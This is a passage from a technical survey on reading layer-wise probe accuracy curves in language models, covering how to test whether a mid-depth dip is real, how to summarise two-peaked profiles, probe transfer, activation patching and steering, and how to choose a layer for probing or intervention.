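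Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the relevant depth differs between tokens. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the vectors from every layer, so that they could follow the same feature through the network. The autoencoder describes each vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, but that layer differed from token to token. The variance of a feature's depth for a single token was on the order of 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. If the standard deviation of a feature's depth were six layers over all tokens, it would be only about 0.6 to 1.9 layers for a single token. The models included Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

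This makes mixing plausible, but it doesn't show that mixing caused any particular valley. The autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest features of each vector, so a probe could still detect a feature that the autoencoder had dropped, and the peaks for a probe are probably wider than the autoencoder's. For mixing to produce a valley, the peak depths must also form separate clusters, since items with peaks spread evenly over the network would produce one broad hump.

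One can check for mixing by recording the log probability of the correct label for each test item at each layer and plotting groups of items separately. The groups should come from a property known in advance, such as word frequency or the number of tokens in a word, because sorting items by their best layer and then plotting the same scores would produce separate peaks even in pure noise. If no such property is available, one can sort the items with one set of probes and plot the scores from a second set trained on different examples.

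### Deciding whether a dip is real

A sensible order is to rule out faults in the fit first, then look for simpler explanations, and only then test the shape.

1. Check which vector each layer number refers to. Then standardise every coordinate at each layer, using the mean and standard deviation of the training items.

2. Choose the penalty separately for each layer on validation items, and train until the training error stops falling. Investigate any layer where the test error is worse than that of a prediction made without the vector.

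3. Repeat the whole profile with control labels and with an untrained copy of the model. Plot these curves beside the main one before subtracting anything.

4. Repeat the fits with several seeds and several training samples, and look at each curve as well as the mean.

5. Test the drop and the recovery on the same held-out items, allowing for the number of layers searched.

6. Repeat the profile with a nonlinear probe.

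The right control labels depend on the property. For a property that many words share, such as inflection, each word can keep one random label throughout. For word identity, subtracting this control can hide a valley, as it did in Gemma 2 2B, so it works better to give every occurrence its own random label. Held-out accuracy should then be at chance at every layer, and a higher score would be a sign of overlap between the training and test data.

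Labels for unrelated properties are another useful control. Tsatsos measured how far additional training turned the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts, and compared it with the turn in 38 directions based on unrelated labels. The safety direction had not turned unusually far. Similarly, if dozens of unrelated properties dip at the same layer, the dip is weak evidence about any one of them. The probes may fit badly at that layer, or the layer may make properties in general harder to decode.

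A dip that also appears in an untrained model must come from the architecture, the tokens or the fitting procedure, since that model hasn't learned anything. A classifier that uses only the words of the text shows how much of a probe's score could come from vocabulary. In the safety study, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for probes on the four base models.

If the nonlinear probe's curve stays level while the linear one dips, the dip is still real, but the information wasn't lost. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap between linear and nonlinear probes, though not across layers. The probes predicted whether a model would solve a problem. When the model reasoned at length, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.76.

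### A test worked through

Suppose a model has 32 layers and 2,000 held-out words, and the accuracy of a lemma probe is 92% at layer 2, 72% at layer 15, 77% at layer 24 and 71% at layer 32. A double dip requires all three changes to be real. For each change, only the words that the probe gets right at one layer and wrong at the other are informative. If the two layers were equally good, such a word would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the test statistic is

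z = |n₁ − n₂| / √(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of words correct only at the first layer and only at the second.

| Change | Correct only at the first layer | Correct only at the second layer | Change in accuracy | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 to 15 | 520 | 120 | −20 points | 15.8 |
| Layer 15 to 24 | 130 | 230 | +5 points | 5.3 |
| Layer 24 to 32 | 260 | 140 | −6 points | 6.0 |

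If the researcher had chosen these four layers in advance, each z would need to exceed 1.64 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. But someone who looks at the whole curve first can choose four of its 33 points, including the embedding, in 40,920 ways. Dividing 5% by that number gives a threshold of about 0.0000012, or a z of 4.71. All three changes pass, and because all of them have to, no further correction for making three comparisons is necessary.

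With 500 words and the same proportions, every z would be half as large. The recovery would have a z of 2.6, which looks convincing on its own but is far below the corrected threshold of 4.71. The correction is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring layers give nearly the same result. Choosing the layers on one set of words and testing them on another is more efficient. The threshold is then 1.64 again, and 500 new words would be enough in this example. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also uses separate data to choose a layer and token position, and uses the test data only once.

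This test treats the words as independent and the probes as fixed. If the same word occurs many times, its occurrences should count as one group. The test also doesn't measure how much the result would change with other training data, so step 4 is necessary. Cross-validation only partly solves this. Tsatsos used eight folds and notes that any two training sets share six of their seven groups of prompts, so the usual confidence intervals are too narrow.

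The published lemma scores allow a rough version of the test. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rises from 69.4% at the midpoint to 79.2% at three-quarters of the depth. If there were about 9,800 test words, as for inflection, this is a net gain of about 960 words. The smallest possible z is 13.5, which assumes that the later probe got right every word the midpoint probe got wrong, giving 2,999 gains and 2,039 losses. By the same reasoning, the two-point recovery in Llama 3.1 8B gives a z of at least 3.2. Correcting for the choice of four of the five reported depths in any of 20 models would raise the threshold to 3.3, so Llama falls just short in this worst case. It would pass if the probes at the two depths agreed on somewhat more words than the worst case assumes, which is likely.

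## Locating a linguistic feature when the profile has two peaks

If a second peak remains after these tests, as it might for word relations in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a single layer number can't describe where the property is easiest to read. But most published summaries of a layer profile are single numbers, usually the average layer or the best layer.

### The average layer and the best layer

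Suppose that a model has ten layers, with scores of 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0 above the lowest point of the curve. With s_ℓ for the score at layer ℓ, the centre of mass is

centre of mass = Σ ℓ·s_ℓ / Σ s_ℓ = 110 / 20 = 5.5

This value lies in the valley, between two layers that both have the minimum score.

Tenney and colleagues used the same formula for BERT, replacing the scores with the weights a probe gives each layer. They also measured how far those weights depart from an even spread, but this can't detect a second peak because it ignores the order of the layers. A single hump with the scores 0, 0, 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 2, 0 and 0 is as uneven as the two-peaked profile and has the same centre. The standard deviation around the centre distinguishes them, since it is 2.6 layers for the two peaks and 1.4 for the hump. But it is 2.9 for a flat curve, which is hard to tell from two peaks.

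Weighting layers by raw accuracy makes the centre of mass a worse guide to where the feature is. If accuracy is 76% at layer 3, 72% at layers 2 and 4, and 70% at every other layer, the centre of mass is 5.46, because nearly all the weight comes from the 70% that every layer shares.

The best layer at least lies on a peak, but which peak may be a matter of luck. Suppose that the two peaks score 84.2% and 83.8% on separate test sets of 1,000 items. The standard error of the difference is

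√(0.842 × 0.158 / 1000 + 0.838 × 0.162 / 1000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points, four times the difference itself. Even if these were the true accuracies, the first peak would come out ahead in only about 60% of repeated experiments. Testing both probes on the same items helps a little. If 52 items are right only at the first peak and 48 only at the second, z is still just 0.4, and at that rate it would take about 24,000 items to reach 1.96. Two models with almost identical curves could therefore have best layers far apart, which would look like a difference in how they process language.

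In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, linear probes predicted the next move of a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as it navigated a grid. Layers 19 and 27 tied for the best score at 50.6%, where chance is 25%. Averaging the two layer numbers would give layer 23, which scored 46.9%, the lowest of the layers between them. The dip may not be real, since the test set had only 52 reasoning chains and layer 24 scored 49.6%, but layer 23 would be a poor choice either way.

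Plotting the whole curve avoids these errors. When a short summary is needed, it can list every layer whose score is within one standard deviation of the best, calculated across cross-validation folds, as Kazei (2026) does in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. One probe in that paper, which predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would correctly answer questions about obscure facts, scored highest at layer 7, but the near-best set ran from layer 1 to layer 28, and Kazei draws no conclusion about depth from it. For a two-peak profile, the summary should list each run of near-best layers separately. In the ten-layer example, this gives "2–4 and 7–9" rather than "2–9", which would include the valley.

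The highest score is also biased upwards. If 29 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about two standard errors on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the bias, but Kazei still treats margins of a couple of points as doubtful because of it.

Some researchers doubt that depth is the right way to describe these models. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the 2019 studies of BERT and found no conclusive evidence that surface features, syntax and meaning appear in that order through the layers. They then built a probe that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed, which revealed stronger regularities than layer depth did.

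### Where the score rises

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose looking for the layers where a score rises instead of those where it is high. Their simplest measure is the gain over the previous layer. A second version gives the probe both layers' vectors at once, so that information the new layer has dropped doesn't count against it:

gain = accuracy(layer i) − accuracy(layer i − 1)

conditional gain = accuracy(layers i and i − 1 together) − accuracy(layer i − 1)

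They then set negative conditional gains to zero and expressed each layer's gain as a share of the total. They applied this to 12-layer BERT models in seven languages, using two pairs of tasks. In the first pair, the tasks were to predict the part of speech of words with their usual tag and of words with a less usual one. In the second, they were to find a word's parent in the syntax tree (the word it depends on) and its grandparent.

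| Task | Best layer | Layer with the largest conditional gain | Share of gains in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less usual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Syntactic parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Syntactic grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

The values are averages over the seven models. Less usual tags are located deeper in the network than usual ones when judged by best layer, but shallower when judged by largest gain. Tenney and colleagues found a similar split in the 24-layer BERT. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the probe put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20. They suggest that many examples are easy to guess early on from shallow cues.

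In the ten-layer example, layers 2 and 3 would receive half of the total gain and layers 7 and 8 the other half. This split correctly shows two rises, but it counts the property twice if the second rise only makes earlier information readable again. Conditioning on the previous layer doesn't solve this, because the layer before the second rise is in the valley. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that strong oscillations would make all their local measures less meaningful, and that the shares don't account for losses.

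A better comparison for two peaks would condition on the first by training one probe on layers 3 and 8 together and another on layer 3 alone. If the combined probe does no better, the late peak adds nothing that a linear probe can use. An improvement is harder to interpret, because two copies of the same feature with independent noise could each give 84.1% and together give 92.1% as the noise partly averages out.

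Gains are also more sensitive to noise than the curve is. If the true curve is flat and each layer's accuracy has an independent error of one point, the average positive gain is 0.56 points per layer. That adds up to about 7 points of false gains over 12 layers and 45 over 80 layers. Averaging over ten seeds, as Kunz and Kuhlmann did, reduces the problem, as does testing every layer on the same items. But the method still suits a shallow network better than the 80-layer models with two peaks.

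### Whether the same direction returns

Training a probe at one peak and testing it, unchanged, at the other shows whether the property lies along the same direction at both depths. In the simplest case, where the noise is equal in all directions, the accuracy of the transferred probe is

accuracy = Φ((s/σ) · cos θ)

where s/σ is the ratio of signal to noise at the second peak and θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the feature's direction there. With a ratio of 2, a probe trained at the second peak scores 97.7%. A transferred probe scores 84.1% if the cosine is 0.5 and 50% if the directions are at right angles.

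A probe can also fail to transfer because all the vectors have shifted by the same amount, which puts every item on one side of the probe's cutoff. Researchers can avoid this by first subtracting each layer's mean vector and scoring the probe by how well it ranks the items.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe at each layer to predict how strongly a model preferred an option, then tested it at every other layer. Probe directions formed one group in layers 2 to 17 and another in layers 29 to 59. Probes from layer 26 onwards worked well at one another's layers, but probes from the early half of the network did poorly in the late half, and vice versa. If relations in the 70-billion-parameter Llama behaved like this, a probe from one peak would fail at the other even though both read the same property. A failed transfer shows that the encoding has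 changed, but the model may still be representing the same property.

The angle between two probes is a poor substitute for testing them. Kazei estimated the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, once with a trained probe and once with the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The two directions were 63° apart (cosine 0.45), although both came from the same layer and data. An angle this large between the probes at two peaks would therefore be weak evidence that they read different features.

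If the probe does transfer, the early signal may have stayed in the residual stream throughout. To check, one can apply the early probe at every layer in between and measure, along its direction, the distance between the class averages and the spread within each class. If the distance shrinks and then grows again relative to the length of the vectors, a later layer probably wrote the feature a second time. If the distance stays the same while the spread rises and falls, other content temporarily obscured the feature. If the transferred probe clearly beats a new probe trained in the valley, this suggests the new probe was poorly fitted, because a well-fitted one could have learned the same direction.

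### Readable information and used information

None of these measurements tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked the related question of whether models whose syntax is easier for a probe to read also make better grammatical judgements. They studied 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including encoders and decoder-only models.

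Their main probe learns a matrix B that turns distances between word vectors into distances in the sentence's syntax tree:

|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ number of steps between words i and j in the tree

Linking the closest words then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of true links it contains. Another probe used the same idea with a more constrained matrix, and a third predicted which word each word depends on. The grammatical test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

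Across the 32 models, none of the three probes' scores significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998), and the best accounted for only about 5% of the variation. On three of four difficult constructions, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only about 40 to 60% of cases for most models. The probe was right if it found the crucial link, such as the one between "guests" and "donate", and the model was right if it judged the sentence pair correctly. Two unrelated outcomes would give similar figures. For example, if the probe is right 60% of the time and the model 70%, they would agree on 54% of items by chance.

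Agarwal and colleagues used only each model's best-scoring layer. In a two-peak profile, picking one peak at random would add noise and hide part of any relationship. This is unlikely to explain the null result, since the tree scores typically peaked once, in the middle layers. A more serious limitation is that most of the models got between 78% and 86% of BLiMP right, which leaves little variation to predict. The study shows that a high syntax score is a poor guide to grammatical ability, but a particular model could still rely on the syntactic information in its best layer.

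To find out what a model relies on, one has to change its vectors. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models completed strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Linear probes partly recovered each position's nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, and recovered distances in the nesting tree more weakly (0.35).

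Removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not affect accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Neither did removing the two most important distance directions, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket in the second layer lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

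The models may still use depth and distance. The researchers fitted those probes after the last layer, where only the output matrix can use what they find. When the researchers instead removed the probe's directions from the vectors that attention uses to match positions, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 out of a possible 1. Since the same directions looked irrelevant after the last layer but necessary in attention, an intervention at the late peak of a two-peaked profile can't settle whether the model used the property at the early peak.

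### Activation patching at the peaks and in the valley

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another input to see whether the model's output changes. Take two prompts that differ in the property and need different answers. Run both, then run the second again with the vector at one position and layer copied from the first. With m for the gap between the two answers' scores, the effect is

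recovery = (m_patched − m_second) / (m_first − m_second)

If m is 3 for the first prompt, −2 for the second and 2 after patching, recovery is 0.8. Patching the probed position at both peaks and in the valley could give several patterns.

| Early peak | Valley | Late peak | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The information stays in this vector, but a linear probe reads it poorly in the valley |
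| High | Low | Low | Other positions collect the information before the valley, and the answer doesn't depend on the late copy |
| High | Low | High | Other positions hold the information during the valley and pass it back |
| Low | Low | High | The information that the answer depends on arrives only after the valley |

Causal attention mostly rules out the third pattern for the identity of the current token. For a double dip, high recovery in the valley would be the most informative result, because it would show that the model still has the information at the depth where the probe does worst.

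Copying a whole vector also copies everything else that differs between the prompts. A narrower patch changes only the part along the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1:

h_new = h_second + ((h_first − h_second) · w) w

If patching the whole vector at a peak gives a recovery of 0.8 and patching only the probe's direction gives 0.1, the model's answer depends mostly on something the probe doesn't use. Patching only the probe's direction is a weak test in the valley, because a probe that performs badly there may have the wrong direction.

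Sharma and colleagues patched their bracket models step by step. Recovery at the closing bracket rose from essentially 0 before the second layer's attention to 1 after it, which locates the retrieval of the opening bracket in that single step. They point out that the value of exactly 1 is not very informative, since restoring the correct vector at that stage guarantees the correct output, but the suddenness of the rise is. Recovery may rise more gradually in deeper models.

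Low recovery from patching a single layer is also weak evidence that the model doesn't need the information. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), patching the target vectors at all layers produced the target answer on all 64 prompts. Patching only the layer under study had 1.4% of that effect in a Qwen model and none in a Llama model. Similarly, in *Stories in Space* (2026), probes at later layers soon stopped detecting the change from steering at one layer, but steering over a range of layers carried through to the output. It therefore makes sense to patch each peak as a block of layers and compare the result with a patch of the whole network.

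Steering also has the opposite weakness, because a large enough push can change the answer in ways the model's ordinary vectors never do. The effective steering vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* were 77 times as long as the natural difference between prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had less than 2% of the effect of patching all layers. Patching uses vectors the model produced itself, so it better tests whether a peak matters in normal operation.

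Patching also needs an answer to measure. The text "A church and organ" contains no question about whether the two things are related, so the model's next word need not depend on the relation. The relation experiments would need prompts that end in a question about the pair, and new profiles measured at the position where the model forms its answer.

### A dip in the model's preferred answer

A mid-depth dip can also describe the model's answer and have nothing to do with a probe. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in something like a negation, so that the correct answer changes from one word to another. At each layer ℓ, Deng applied the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to the vector and computed

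margin(ℓ) = score of one answer − score of the other

D(ℓ) = margin(ℓ) for the first prompt − margin(ℓ) for the second

The sign of D at the last layer is the model's decision. The "wrong-dip" is the largest magnitude D reaches with the opposite sign between 25% and 90% of depth. If D ends at +4 but falls as low as −2 in that range, the wrong-dip is 2.

This procedure doesn't involve training a probe, and a probe's accuracy might not dip at all. If D is reliably negative at some layer, the two prompts are easy to tell apart there, and a probe trained at that layer would learn to reverse the sign. A D near 0 would be worse for the probe than a D of −2. The wrong-dip therefore isn't a case of the double dip, and it can occur at a layer where the property is perfectly readable.

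Reading the middle layers with the output matrix can also exaggerate the dip. Deng tested this by moving mid-layer vectors into a neutral prompt and seeing which answer the model favoured. With this method, the average dip in Llama fell from 0.72 to 0.023, but it remained substantial in several Qwen2.5 models.

The size of the dip predicted which answers would change when late layers were altered. Deng compressed the feedforward steps of late layers in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters by replacing their weight matrices with simpler approximations. Compression was 3 to 7 times as likely to change the answer on items with a large dip in the intact model as on items with a small one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the contributions of the last 15% of layers lowered accuracy only from 98% to 95%, but the changed answers were concentrated in the third of items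 with the largest dips, where 11% of answers changed. None changed in the third with the smallest dips. Deng concludes that late layers correct an answer that the middle layers get wrong.

On a second task, which asked who did what to whom, compressing the middle layers was also more likely to change the answers to items with large dips, so the link isn't confined to late layers. Items with large dips may be vulnerable to structural damage in general. Storing the weights with fewer bits also changed some answers, but the size of the dip hardly predicted which ones.

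In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the dip was also nearly unrelated to how often an item's answer changed when Deng altered the text before it (the correlation was about 0.08). Across 12 models the correlation was −0.58, so models with larger dips were, if anything, less sensitive to the prompt's wording. A dip in the middle of a network is therefore not a general sign of an unreliable answer.

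### Choosing a layer in practice

A researcher who wants one layer for a monitor or an intervention has to choose between the peaks, and the best choice depends on the purpose. If a probe must work on new kinds of text, its performance on such text is a better criterion than its score on familiar data. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how difficult a question is. In Llama 3.1 8B, the layer that was best within one language gave a rank correlation in other languages that was 0.177 lower on average than the layer that transferred best. The layer that transferred best was shallower, and it was still close to the best within the original language. A similar test could decide between two peaks of equal height.

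Probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to which layer to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles sound and images as well as text, at its best probe layer worked no better than using a random direction. Steering several layers between roughly 50% and 75% of depth was about 26 times as strong. That comparison changes both the depth and the number of layers, so depth may account for only part of the difference.

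In speech models, the relationship between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering varies from case to case. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found essentially no correlation between the two for speaker gender in Whisper, where the best layer index was 9 for probing and 23 for steering. For speaker age in HuBERT, the two agreed well, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering.

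*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) had more success with d′, a measure of how far apart two classes lie. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and trying the top three layers by d′ raised this to 97%. These approaches took 5 and 15 test runs, instead of 110. d′ may have worked better partly because it has no ceiling. On a two-peak profile, the top three layers could all be neighbours on the same peak, so it would be safer to try the highest-scoring layer from each peak and one layer from the valley.

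A method from November 2026 selects a layer without any labels. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* uses the Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, which estimates how a small change to a vector at layer ℓ would change the final layer. Averaging this effect over many texts gives a matrix J_ℓ, which translates the vector h into probabilities for words that the model is inclined to produce:

P_ℓ = softmax(W_out · J_ℓ · h)

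where W_out is the output matrix. The researchers choose a set of words related to the property, such as "left" and "up" for movement, and add up their probabilities. They call the logarithm of this sum loudness and pick the layer where it is highest on average.

In GPT-OSS-20B, layer 15 was the loudest. A linear probe at that layer predicted the next move with 80.0% accuracy, compared with 81.8% at layer 17, the best layer. But accuracy was between 79.5% and 81.8% at every layer from 11 to 20, so choosing the middle layer would have worked about as well, as the researchers acknowledge. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the method chose layer 27, one of the two tied layers. The researchers had fitted the lens at only nine layers of that model, and tested one readable property in one environment.

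Loudness can also have two peaks, and taking only the highest value would then hide one of them. The method also needs words that express the property. These are easy to find for "left" and "right" but much harder to find for whether a church and an organ are related, or whether a noun is plural.

Loudness was more useful for choosing tokens. Within each reasoning chain, probes did better at the loudest positions than at random ones at every layer, by 12 to 16 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 25 in Qwen. In Qwen, probes at the two tied layers scored less than 4 points higher than at the lowest-scoring layer between them, so the choice of token mattered far more than the choice of peak.
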